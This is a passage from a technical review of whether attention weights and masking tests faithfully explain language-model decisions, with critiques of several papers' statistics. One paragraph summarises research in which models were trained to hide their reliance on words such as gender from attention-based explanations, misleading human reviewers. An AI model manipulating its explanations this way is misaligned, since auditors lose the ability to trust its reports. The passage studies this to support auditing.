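Wiegreffe (a co-author of the CAML paper) and Pinter answered Jain and Wallace later that year. They objected that weak correlation with gradients doesn't rule out attention as an explanation, because gradients aren't a record of what the model used either. They also changed the test of alternative weights by training new models to predict well while attending differently from the original, instead of replacing the weights in a finished model.

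Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights contain real information about the words by imposing them on a much simpler network that processes each word separately. Weights from the trained recurrent model helped this network more than weights it learned for itself, which in turn helped more than equal weights. The original attention had therefore picked out words that are useful for the task even without the encoder that produced it, which is good evidence that attention is not arbitrary. The result is weaker evidence that the recurrent model relied on those words, because words that help a second model are not necessarily the ones the first model used.

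Meister, Lazov and colleagues later repeated both kinds of attack on three classification datasets. When they froze the BiLSTM's other parameters and trained only its attention to differ from the original, accuracy fell from 82–91 percent to 76–78 percent. When they trained the whole model, attention could differ just as much with no loss of accuracy. They infer that the retrained encoder had moved information to other positions. However, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training the whole model this way failed to produce different attention on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Alternative attention weights may be harder to find when an answer depends on a few specific words.

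For an audit, the most worrying result from this period is that attention can be deliberately manipulated to conceal what a model relies on. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) marked certain words as impermissible and trained models to give them little attention. The models still relied on those words and lost surprisingly little accuracy. In one experiment, the manipulated attention led human participants to think that a model biased against gender minorities did not use gender.

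The hospital that has to show that insurance status played no part in coding has a similar problem. If its vendor trains the model to keep attention away from insurance terms, the highlights will leave those terms out whether or not the model uses them. Pruthi and colleagues show that a model can be trained this way, but they don't show that ordinary training has the same effect. Still, a reviewer who sees only the weights can't tell the two situations apart.

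### Testing whether sparsity helps

All of these models used softmax, so attention with exact zeros might still do better. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, using the film reviews and sports posts above and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains single sentences from film reviews. They trained a BiLSTM and a transformer with two layers and one attention head, and compared softmax with sparsemax and a range of sparsegen settings.

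They began with the vectors that attention selects. For each vector, they computed how strongly it responded to every word in the text and rescaled these influences to sum to one. They then measured how widely the influence was spread, using normalized entropy:

entropy = −(sum over *i* of influence(*i*) × log influence(*i*)) / log(number of words)

The normalized entropy is 0 if a single word accounts for all the influence and 1 if every word contributes equally. The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. The BiLSTM with sparsemax averaged 0.72 on IMDb reviews, which is equivalent to an equal split among about 42 words in a review of average length (179 tokens). The lowest average, 0.46, is equivalent to an equal split among about nine words in a sports post of average length. When a reviewer sees one highlighted word, the vector at that position typically depends on many other words.

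The table gives the main results, with softmax first and sparsemax second in each cell. The correlations use gradients.

| Model and dataset | Entropy of word influence on each vector | τ, attention and importance of words | τ, attention and importance of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.36, 0.31 | 0.77, 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.75, 0.68 | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.78, 0.98 |
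| BiLSTM, SST | 0.93, 0.91 | 0.25, 0.45 | 0.80, 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.76, 0.72 | 0.67, 0.44 | 0.76, 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.48, 0.46 | 0.54, 0.47 | 0.62, 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.73, 0.63 | 0.72, 0.67 | 0.89, 0.88 |

With sparsemax, the BiLSTM's attention weights ranked the vectors by importance almost perfectly, but their agreement with the importance of the words stayed between 0.25 and 0.45. Sparse attention can therefore show accurately which vectors the final layer used while being a poor guide to which words mattered.

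Meister and colleagues also suggest that sparsity may reduce the agreement between attention and word importance, by encouraging the encoder to mix words more. The entropy figures don't support this explanation, since sparsemax lowered the entropy in five of the six comparisons, though usually by little. They also report that agreement fell on IMDb as they raised the sparsegen parameter λ. Agreement on IMDb was also lower with sparsemax, falling from 0.67 to 0.44 for the transformer. Results on the other datasets were mixed, and agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.45 for the BiLSTM on SST. When importance was measured by leave-one-out instead of gradients, agreement fell in three of the six comparisons and rose in the other three.

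Some of the fall on IMDb may come from the statistic. Sparsemax gives most words a weight of zero, so their weights tie, but their gradients rarely do, and the version of τ in this study lowers the score when only one ranking has ties. If attention keeps ten words of a 179-word review, τ can't exceed about 0.33, even if those ten have the largest gradients and are in the right order. More zeros lower this maximum, so the correlation could fall even if the selection stayed perfect. The vectors don't have this problem, because under sparsemax a vector with zero weight also has zero gradient, so the ties coincide.

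The ceiling still reflects a real effect. The unselected words have gradients above zero because the encoder has copied some of their content into selected positions. But the correlation doesn't show whether enough content was copied to matter.

### A contradiction in the direction of the effect

Meister and colleagues also asked whether sparse attention makes the output itself depend on fewer words. They again used entropy, this time to measure how widely importance for the output was spread across the words, and correlated it with λ. All six correlations were negative, from −0.41 to −0.94. They conclude that importance spreads over more words as attention becomes sparser.

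That conclusion doesn't follow from Meister and colleagues' definitions. They define a larger λ as sparser, which is correct for sparsegen. A negative correlation would then mean that importance becomes more concentrated as attention gets sparser, the opposite of what they conclude. The version in the conference proceedings has the same definition, negative values and conclusion. Either the signs or the conclusion must be wrong, and readers can't tell which from the paper.

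It is therefore not safe to report a direction. Their remaining finding is that the entropy of word importance was quite high in every setting, so sparse attention didn't reduce the input to a few decisive words. This finding comes from only three small classification tasks, and they call their analysis preliminary. They also mention that Treviso and Martins found the opposite, with sparsity making attention more useful for explaining decisions.

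### What these comparisons can't settle

Gradients and leave-one-out are also imperfect measures of importance, so neither can serve as ground truth for judging attention. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a word's vector, and usually no edit to the text would produce that change. Jain and Wallace also held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, so their gradients omit any influence a word has by changing where the model attends. Leave-one-out underrates repeated information because the other mentions remain when one is removed. In the earlier example, all three mentions of the aneurysm can therefore rank below a less important word that occurs once.

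The two measures can also disagree badly. For Meister and colleagues' softmax transformer on the sports posts, attention had a τ of 0.54 with the words' gradients but 0.05 with leave-one-out, so it looks moderately faithful by the first measure and useless by the second. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the same problem among importance measures generally. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every such method depends on assumptions, for example about what it means for a word to be absent.

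Kendall's τ is also a poor measure of a highlight because it counts every pair of words, and most pairs in a long document consist of two unimportant words. In a discharge summary of 1,858 tokens, the average in the diabetes task, if attention and gradients agreed perfectly on the ten most important words and ordered the rest at random, τ would be about 0.01, even though those ten words would give a reviewer an excellent highlight. Two rankings can also agree moderately overall but share none of their top ten words. Serrano and Smith's removal tests avoid this problem because they begin with the items that have the most attention.

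The design of the models also limits the evidence. Apart from Meister and colleagues' small transformer, the models are mostly recurrent or convolutional networks with one or two attention layers after an encoder. In a current language model, attention does much of the copying between positions, so the weights record at least some of it. But a reviewer would have to trace the weights through every layer, and the 2019 experiments don't show how well that would work.

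### From correlation to intervention

Research on transformers has since moved from observing attention to changing it. Kadem and Zheng describe early experiments that removed whole attention heads and measured the loss in performance. The heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important. Some heads that attended strongly to neighbouring words mattered little, while heads for rare words were essential despite their lower average weights. Removing one head at a time can also mislead, because if two heads do the same job, each looks unnecessary while the other remains.

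Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, combine attention weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each weight. They multiply each weight by its gradient, drop negative gradients, and average over all heads and layers. They then use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players, to turn the result into a score for each token. They acknowledge that the scores are faithful to a simplified stand-in for the model, and explain the model itself only as far as the stand-in resembles it. Their language experiments use BERT, which reads a whole text at once, rather than a model that writes text token by token.

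Dangal and Shakya (2026) studied models of that second kind, called decoders, in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They tested GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. According to an earlier hypothesis, function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) help a model retrieve information from its context. Dangal and Shakya asked whether more attention to these tokens would help the model further.

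Their method adds a constant to the score of every function token before softmax, in all heads and layers. A constant of 2 multiplies each function token's weight by about seven before softmax rescales the weights to sum to 1. After rescaling, mean attention at function tokens rose by 16 to 24 percent, for example from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT. These increases are relative to a small starting value, so the experiment did not move 16 to 24 percent of the model's total attention.

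Dangal and Shakya found that the change did not significantly improve GPT-2 or the smaller LLaMA. In OPT, it helped by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and hurt by up to 1.5 at longer ones, with a net effect close to zero. The larger LLaMA got worse by up to 5 points, but this result rests on only two runs. They conclude that attention mostly reflects the computation rather than controlling it, and that function tokens contribute through the information stored in their vectors. If so, methods that save memory by discarding the tokens with the least accumulated attention may discard tokens that matter.

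The experiment supports only a weaker conclusion. The paper confirms the shift in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, but many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. It also uses "degradation" both for attention that falls with distance and for predictions that get worse, and doesn't make clear which one the percentage points measure in this experiment. Giving extra attention to every comma and preposition is also a blunt intervention, so a null result from it is weak evidence about whether a model relied on the particular contract clause it attended to when it gave a date.

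Their retrieval test is closer to a reviewer's problem. Each text contained four facts about people with invented names, and they checked whether the model ranked the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84 percent of trials and the smaller LLaMA in 58.5 percent. Average attention at that distance was 82 percent lower than at 5 tokens in OPT and 90 percent lower in LLaMA. Attention therefore fell less in the model that retrieved better, as one would expect if attention mattered, so Dangal and Shakya are wrong to present the result as the opposite of what attention would predict.

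Their results include better evidence for their view. Both models succeeded in only about 36 percent of trials when the fact was 10 tokens away, so retrieval improved with distance while average attention fell. But moving the fact also changed its distance from the competing facts, which may have made the facts easier to tell apart.

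## Masking the selected tokens and measuring the change

Dangal and Shakya altered the attention weights but not the text. Researchers can also hide part of the text, as leave-one-out does for single words. A masking test hides all the selected tokens, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. They also proposed two measures of faithfulness that later studies still use:

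comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the selected words

sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the selected words alone

Confidence is the probability the model assigns to the answer it gave on the full text. Suppose a model assigns the aneurysm code with a confidence of 0.90. Its confidence falls to 0.50 without the highlighted words and to 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.40, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Either number can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident when its supposed evidence was removed, which should worry a reviewer.

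If a method ranks tokens instead of selecting them, researchers must choose how many count as selected. DeYoung and colleagues average the scores they get from selecting the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens. Some of their results for models with an attention layer follow, including results for LIME, which alters the text many times and fits a simple model to the outputs.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: attention | LIME | Random | Sufficiency: attention | LIME | Random |
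|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| Claim checking (FEVER) | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

Attention clearly beat a random ranking on film reviews but not on claim checking. On sentence pairs, it was slightly better than random by one measure and worse by the other. LIME did best throughout, but it had an advantage because it computes its scores by altering the text in much the same way as the test does.

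DeYoung and colleagues didn't run these tests on models that select words first and predict only from the selection, because they regard such models as faithful by construction. The "Iran" review is a good reason to test those models too.

### A routing gate under the same test

Arthanari and colleagues ran a masking test on a learned selector. Their model, SEWN, has a gate that scores every token and splits its vector between two streams, a small one meant for function words and a larger one with four layers copied from BERT. One version of the gate starts from a hand-built list of function words and lowers their scores. The other version, the contextual gate, learns everything from the training signal.

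They used 200 examples each from BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, and SWAG, which asks for the best continuation of a sentence. In each example, they separately masked the 20 percent of tokens that the gate ranked highest, the 20 percent it ranked lowest, and five random samples of 20 percent, and measured the drop in the model's confidence each time. The test required masking the top tokens to lower confidence significantly more than masking random ones, and masking random ones to lower it significantly more than masking the bottom ones.

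| Gate | Task | Accuracy | Drop, top 20% | Drop, bottom 20% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With word list | BoolQ | 68.9 | 0.115 | 0.122 | Fail |
| Contextual | BoolQ | 69.2 | 0.123 | 0.010 | Pass |
| With word list | SWAG | 63.7 | 0.173 | 0.061 | Top no better than random |
| Contextual | SWAG | 63.8 | 0.394 | 0.060 | Pass |

On BoolQ, the tokens that the word-list gate marked as unimportant mattered as much as the ones it marked as important. Checking accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because the two gates were within half a point of each other on both tasks. Even a gate fixed at one half for every token reached 68.8 percent accuracy on BoolQ.

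Masking the top tokens on BoolQ caused similar drops for the two gates, 0.115 and 0.123. Almost all of the difference between the gates came from masking the bottom 20 percent, because the word-list gate put some useful text in that group. Its list covers determiners, prepositions and auxiliary verbs, and a word like "can" may well decide a yes/no question. This gate would therefore mislead a reviewer who assumed that words outside the highlight didn't matter.

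The contextual gate's success was also fragile. When Arthanari and colleagues replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a similar model with a different vocabulary, both gates passed on SWAG but the contextual gate failed on BoolQ. They tried word lists of several sizes and a list of 839 random tokens, but found no explanation for the failure. The contextual gate also failed on BoolQ when they removed the small stream from the BERT version. It passed again after they trained this reduced model to copy the full model's gate scores, with a top drop of 0.099 and a bottom drop of 0.022.

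Arthanari and colleagues then compared the gate with other ways of ranking tokens on PubMedQA, a set of yes/no questions about biomedical research with passages averaging 365 tokens. For ordinary BERT, raw attention in the last layer gave a top drop of 0.294. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace tokens through the model, gave 0.159. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, gave 0.231 but took about 46 times the computation of a normal run. All three methods passed, and the contextual gate's 0.228 was no better than raw attention or integrated gradients. The researchers withdrew their expectation that routing would offer something ordinary models could not.

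A version of SEWN with hard selection, in which the large stream reads only the 128 highest-ranked tokens, had the largest top drop, at 0.328. The paper describes it as the most faithful method in the comparison. But the gate's score comes from masking SEWN's input, while the attention score comes from masking BERT's input. The size of a drop depends on the ranking, but also on how confident the model was and how much masked text disrupts its predictions. The comparison would be cleaner if every method ranked tokens for the same model.

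### Is it the ranking or the bottleneck?

Hard selection might pass a masking test even if it selects badly, because excluded tokens have little chance to affect the output. To test this, Arthanari and colleagues trained a version that gives the large stream 128 random tokens. They also tried ranking tokens by a separate BERT's attention, and rebuilt Mixture-of-Depths, a published method in which half the tokens skip every other layer.

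| How the model picks tokens on PubMedQA | Accuracy | Drop, top 20% | Drop, bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual gate, no hard selection | 83.1 | 0.228 | 0.024 |
| Learned gate, hard selection | 82.7 | 0.328 | 0.006 |
| Random, hard selection | 80.1 | 0.043 | 0.031 |
| Attention of a separate BERT, hard selection | 83.1 | 0.279 | 0.067 |
| Mixture-of-Depths | 83.2 | 0.124 | 0.052 |

Random selection lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points, because the rest of the model adjusts during training to whatever selection it gets (co-adaptation). With random selection, the drop from masking the top tokens did not differ significantly from the drop from masking the bottom tokens (p = 0.45). If the two sets mattered equally, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 45 percent of the time. Arthanari and colleagues conclude that the faithfulness result comes from the learned ranking, not the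 bottleneck.

The control doesn't support that conclusion, because the random selector draws a new set of tokens on every pass. In a passage of 365 tokens, 20 percent is 73 tokens. Whether the 73 masked tokens ranked highest or lowest in the first draw, on average about 26 of them are among the 128 the model reads on the second pass. Both sets are random samples relative to the second draw, so their expected drops are equal and the control was bound to fail. Arthanari and colleagues attribute the failure to the redrawing, but they still treat the result as ruling out the bottleneck.

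A fixed random selection, drawn once for each passage and kept during masking, would have been fairer. Masking the top 73 tokens would then blank more than half of what the large stream reads, masking 73 random tokens would blank about a fifth of it, and masking the bottom 73 would blank none. Such a selector might well pass the whole test without having learned anything. In one sense it would deserve to pass, because its selection would accurately record what the large stream read. A masking test checks whether the model used the selected tokens, so a fixed random selector can pass it while choosing badly.

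Hard selection probably lowers the bottom drop. The lowest-ranked 20 percent of tokens in a typical PubMedQA passage never reach the large stream, and the drop was 0.006 with hard selection compared with 0.024 without it. But the version that ranked tokens by a separate BERT's attention had the same bottleneck and a bottom drop of 0.067. Excluding tokens from the large stream doesn't guarantee a low bottom drop, partly because SEWN's small stream still processes every token and partly because the model selects again after masking and can choose different tokens. Because these models were trained separately, we can't tell from the table how much of the learned gate's 0.006 comes from the bottleneck.

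Mixture-of-Depths failed for a less serious reason. Masking its top tokens caused a far larger drop than masking random ones, but masking its bottom tokens caused a drop of 0.052, slightly above the 0.049 for random tokens. A reviewer who only wants to know whether the highlighted text mattered could accept this failure.

The bottom-20-percent test is also much easier to pass than DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency test, although Arthanari and colleagues present it as a check of the same property. It leaves 80 percent of the passage in place, so passing it doesn't show that the model could answer from the tokens it selected alone. Arthanari and colleagues acknowledge that several different rankings could pass their test, and that they didn't correct for the large number of comparisons they made.

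### Why masking can mislead

A model learns from complete texts, so a text with every fifth word missing is unlike anything in its training data. When the model's confidence drops, the cause may be the lost evidence or the damage to the text. Comparing with random masking only partly helps, because removing a verb damages a sentence more than removing an adjective. The problem is worse for sufficiency, since a few isolated words look even less like a discharge summary. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that altered texts should resemble the training data. One way to achieve this is to include masked texts in training, but an auditor usually has to test the hospital's model as it is.

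Redundant evidence causes the opposite error. As with leave-one-out, if a highlight covers only one of the three mentions of the aneurysm, its comprehensiveness can be close to zero even if the model used all three. Experiments with planted copies can measure this effect directly.

The scores also depend on how much text the tester hides and on whether the change is measured in probabilities or their logarithms. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) applies both measures to language models, hiding one to five tokens in short contexts and 1 to 5 percent of the tokens in long ones. It uses the logarithm of the answer's probability, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.50 counts the same as a fall from 0.09 to 0.05. DeYoung and colleagues' version uses the probability itself, so the first fall counts ten times as much as the second.

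Even without these problems, the two measures can disagree. Suppose the note mentions "aneurysm" three times but names the liver artery only once, and the model's confidence in the code is 0.90. Confidence is 0.50 if the model sees only one mention of "aneurysm", and 0.89 if only that mention is deleted. For the artery's name, the corresponding figures are 0.10 and 0.60. Sufficiency favours highlighting "aneurysm", because confidence drops less when only the highlighted text is kept (0.40 against 0.80). Comprehensiveness favours highlighting the artery, because confidence drops more when the highlighted text is deleted (0.30 against 0.01). In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that such reversals are possible for these two measures and for a third, infidelity, which tests whether importance scores predict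 the effect of small changes to the input. They conclude that choosing a measure is not a neutral technical decision and must be justified by the purpose of the explanation. A hospital that wants to know whether the code depended on the artery's name needs comprehensiveness.

Mihaila (2026, *Learning to Explain*) evaluates explanations by their agreement with human annotators rather than by masking, partly because of unnatural inputs and redundancy. He calls this more principled for high-stakes uses, but it measures plausibility, not faithfulness, so the problems with masking are a better reason to fix that test than to replace it.

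### Retraining after masking

One solution is to retrain the model on masked text, so that the masked test examples resemble its training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this method for images as ROAR (remove and retrain). The experimenter removes the supposedly important part of every example, trains a new model on what remains and checks whether accuracy falls more than it does after random removal.

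The test still fails when tokens are redundant. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." An importance measure may correctly rank "great" first, but a model retrained without that word can learn to use "liked", and its accuracy stays high. The paper's version of the test, Recursive ROAR, masks another 10 percent of the tokens each round and recomputes importance after each retraining. Once "great" is masked, a faithful measure should rank "liked" first, and the next round masks it too.

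They summarise the result as a percentage. A score of 0 means that masking the top-ranked tokens lowers accuracy no more than masking random ones, and 100 means that accuracy falls at once to the level of a fully masked text. On Jain and Wallace's datasets, attention in a BiLSTM scored 66 percent on the diabetes-code task, 30 percent on IMDb reviews, 16 percent on SST, and 8 percent on the anemia-type task, where the uncertainty was almost as large as the score. Attention was among the best measures on every task except SST, where integrated gradients scored 38 percent.

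This result favours attention more than the 2019 correlations did. On the diabetes task, attention agreed only weakly with gradients, yet the tokens it ranked highest carried much of the information needed for the code. Madsen and colleagues also found that masking the first 10 or 20 percent of tokens usually caused the largest drop in accuracy. Importance measures seem better at finding the top words than at ordering the rest, which makes them suitable for highlighting.

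With retraining, however, the test evaluates an architecture and not a particular trained model, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. If the hospital's model ignores the operation report, a retrained copy may learn to use it, so we learn little from the result about the code that the original assigned. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. Ten levels of masking with five training runs each require fifty trained models for one importance measure on one dataset, and Madsen and colleagues expect the procedure to be difficult with large language models.

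Masking can also leak the label. If the measure marks "bad" as the reason for negative labels, the procedure removes "bad" from negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones. The retrained model can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. This leakage makes a measure look less faithful than it is. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR scores related to how blurry an importance map is.

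### Keeping the same amount of text

Soft-NS and Soft-NC, two measures from 2024, avoid cutting a ranking at a fixed point. They treat each word's importance score, between 0 and 1, as a probability. For the sufficiency version, Soft-NS, the tester keeps each word's vector with that probability and otherwise sets it to zero. For the comprehensiveness version, Soft-NC, the tester removes it with that probability. The formulas compare the model's predictions for the next token before and after:

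Soft-NS = max(0, *D*(blank) − *D*(kept)) / *D*(blank)

Soft-NC = *D*(removed) / *D*(blank)

*D* is the Hellinger distance between the new prediction and the original one. It is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. *D*(blank) is the distance when every vector is zero.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that Soft-NS favors methods that give every word a high score. The expected number of kept words is the sum of the scores, so these methods keep more of the text and get a better Soft-NS for that reason alone. On IMDb reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, attention kept 17 and DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, kept 20. Random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, against 0.052 for attention and 0.087 for DeepLIFT,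 so they ranked as more faithful than either method by the original measure.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

average of (score of word *i*)^α = π

Squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the expected number of kept words from 1.5 to about 1.1 without changing their order. Huang and Chan test every method at targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. When the methods kept equal amounts of text, random scores ranked last on the sufficiency measure for both models tested, as they should.

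The comprehensiveness results are less clear. On one model, Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, came first with an average of 0.919 over five datasets, compared with 0.779 for random scores and 0.768 for raw attention. These averages depend heavily on BoolQ, where scores ranged from about 1.6 to 2.4 because partly blanked text changed the prediction more than completely blank text did. Without BoolQ, raw attention averages 0.57, Grad-ELLM 0.55 and random scores 0.50, so the claim that Grad-ELLM is the most faithful by this measure depends largely on one dataset.

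A bigger problem for anyone who wants a short highlight is that most methods beat random scores only when π was above 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the wrong words highest. They also note that zeroed vectors are still unnatural inputs, which the correction for the amount of text doesn't fix.

The tester can also choose whether the model recomputes its attention on the altered text or keeps the values from the original run. SEWN's random control did not hold the model's choices fixed in this way.

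### Searching for a sufficient set

Instead of testing a selection after the fact, a search can look for one that passes. Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-of-Evidence*, do this for models that predict outcomes in intensive care. The evidence units are hourly windows of vital signs and laboratory values, and chunks of about three sentences from radiology reports. The search starts with nothing, adds one unit at a time and keeps the eight best sets at each step. It scores a set as follows:

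score = confidence in the original answer + λ × (1 − |*p*(full) − *p*(set)|) − μ × number of units

Here *p* is the predicted probability of the outcome, λ is 1 and μ is 0.05. The middle term favors sets that reproduce the original probability, not just the original answer. The search may not find the smallest possible set, though exhaustive checks on small sets found almost nothing better.

Nnamdi and colleagues measure success by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random one who didn't. For deaths in hospital, AUROC was 0.806 with the full model and 0.800 with five units. Across six tasks, including one on software faults, five units kept at least 98 percent of the full model's AUROC. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, did equally well with five units on hospital deaths, so the search mainly helps with fewer than five.

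AUROC depends only on how the model orders patients, so it can stay the same even when individual predictions change. On a second hospital dataset, five units preserved 98 percent of the AUROC, but the predicted probability shifted by 12 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 points in the main dataset.

Removing the five units lowered confidence in the original answer by only 0.11 on average. The model could therefore reach much the same answer from the remaining evidence, which is unsurprising when consecutive hours contain similar readings. Removing the five highest-scoring units instead lowered confidence by 0.14, but those units reproduced the original probability only half as accurately. The two measures rank the methods in opposite orders, as Shanklin and colleagues warn, although the difference between the two drops is small.

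The count of five also omits the labels from the latest chest X-ray and the measurements from the latest electrocardiogram, which the model always receives. The search never considers removing these inputs, so they don't appear in the evidence set, although they may account for part of the prediction. A proper baseline would be the prediction from these inputs alone. The predictors were also trained only on complete records, so a record with 19 of its 24 hours blanked is as unfamiliar to them as heavily masked text is to a language model.

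Two of the patients in the paper show how a reviewer could read too much into a sufficient set. For one patient at high risk of death, eight hourly windows brought the search's sufficiency score to 0.840. The search then added a radiology passage about fluid in the lungs, and the score fell to 0.833. Nnamdi and colleagues say that the passage provides a clinically interpretable grounding for the prediction, and a doctor would find it convincing, but adding it did not improve the score.

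The other patient died after the model predicted a low risk. Nnamdi and colleagues say the search revealed that the model had relied on stable oxygen levels and ignored signs of declining consciousness. The selected hours alone reproduce the low-risk prediction, but each contains many measurements, and the full model also read the other hours. To show that the model ignored the consciousness scores, someone would have to change them in the record and run the full model again.

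## Experiments in which the needed evidence is known in advance

When masking a sentence in natural text doesn't change a model's answer, a tester often can't tell whether the model ignored the sentence or found the same fact elsewhere in the text. Experimenters can remove much of this doubt by writing the text themselves. Suppose the context is a list of made-up records such as "The code for NARO is 4821", and the question asks for NARO's code. Because the number is random and occurs only once, a model that reliably gives the right code must have got it from that record. If a selector drops the record, experimenters can count that as an error.

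The answer key lists the records the task requires. A model may still find a shortcut, so the experimenter also has to hide those records and check that the answer changes.

### One relevant picture among nine

Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) used an early design of this kind in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*. They built each input from nine small pictures. One showed a car, a plane or a bird and determined the label, while the other eight showed unrelated things. A focus network scored each picture separately, softmax turned the scores into weights, and a classifier received only the weighted average. The training data gave the label but not the position of the relevant picture. The researchers then counted how often that picture got the highest weight.

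The model classified 95 percent of the test inputs correctly but put the highest weight on the right picture in only 80 percent. Simpler versions, with points in a plane instead of pictures, show how this can happen. In one, the model always classified correctly but put the highest weight on the relevant item only about 67 percent of the time. The focus network had learned to pick out two of the three classes and treated the third as background. When neither was present, the weight often fell on irrelevant items, and the classifier had learned to output the third class. The answer still depended on the relevant item in those cases, because replacing it with an item from another class would have changed the answer. In another version, the classifier could tell the classes apart from a nearly equal average of all nine items, so training did little to push the focus network toward the relevant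 one.

Pandey and colleagues conclude that sparse alternatives to softmax can improve focus. Sparsemax raised correct focus on the pictures from 80 to 91 percent with similar accuracy. But when the model averaged features from a later layer instead of the raw pictures, both methods scored 86 percent. They were also within a percentage point of each other on the points in a plane, so sparsemax clearly helped in one of four comparisons.

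They also tested hard attention, in which the classifier sees only the highest-weighted item. On the points, they report 97 percent accuracy with the right item selected 12 percent of the time. This can't be correct as described. The irrelevant items carry no information about the label, so the classifier can see one of them and still be right in at most a third of all cases. Adding the 12 percent in which it sees the right item limits overall accuracy to about 45 percent.

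### Allchin's records

Allchin applied the same idea to small language models. Each context has 32 blocks of eight tokens, and each block holds one record with a key and a value. A question at the end names a key, and the model has to return the value. In the simplest task, one record matches. In others, several identical records match, or the same key appears several times with different values and only the last value is correct. In the multi-hop task, the model has to follow a chain of three records.

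He trained five dense-attention models, each with 10.7 million parameters, on a mixture of these tasks and then froze them. To hide a block, he prevented every token outside it from attending to it in any layer, without moving the other tokens. On the single-record task, hiding the matching record changed the answer in 98 percent of the cases the model had solved, and hiding a random other record never did. Overwriting a record with filler had the same effect as hiding it in all 200 cases he checked. The test therefore measures reliance on the record fairly directly, and unnatural text is less of a concern than when masking a discharge summary.

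Allchin then trained selectors that read the context and the question and keep 10 percent of the blocks, which rounds down to three. The frozen model has to answer with everything else hidden, and he calls its accuracy under this restriction routed accuracy. He trained the same selector in two ways:

- **On attention.** The selector learns to match how the frozen model's attention at the answer position is distributed over the blocks. This is the approach that Ahmad and Yun use in SpotAttention, except that their selector chooses again for each query.
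- **On evidence sets.** The selector learns to keep the records that determine the answer by construction, after masking has confirmed that they are sufficient. If there are several identical records, any one of them counts as correct.

The selectors use the same architecture, inputs and examples, so the comparison isolates the effect of the training target. Allchin also swapped the loss functions between the two targets, and the results depended on the target rather than the loss.

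When one record was enough, the target made little difference. Routed accuracy was 0.96 with attention as the target and 0.99 with evidence sets, compared with 0.93 for the dense model with the full context, so hiding the irrelevant records helped slightly. On contexts four times as long as those in training, the gap between the targets widened. Accuracy was 0.62 with attention and 0.73 with evidence sets, though the dense model's was only 0.32.

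### How attention can miss the middle record

Suppose the question asks about Anna, and three of the 32 records read "Anna → Boris", "Boris → Clara" and "Clara → 4821". Answering requires all three, but the model can combine two of them before it reaches the question. While it processes the last record, a lower layer can find the earlier record that points to Clara and copy "Boris" into the last record's vector. At the answer position, the model reads "Boris" from the first record and uses it to find the last one directly. The model has therefore used the middle record without attending to it from the answer position.

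Something similar happened in some of Allchin's models. One of the five never learned the multi-hop task, so he excluded that model. The other four solved the task at least 98 percent of the time with the full context.

| Frozen model | Selector trained on attention | Selector trained on evidence sets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| D | 0.93 | 0.99 |

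*Routed accuracy on multi-hop questions, averaged over three selectors per model.*

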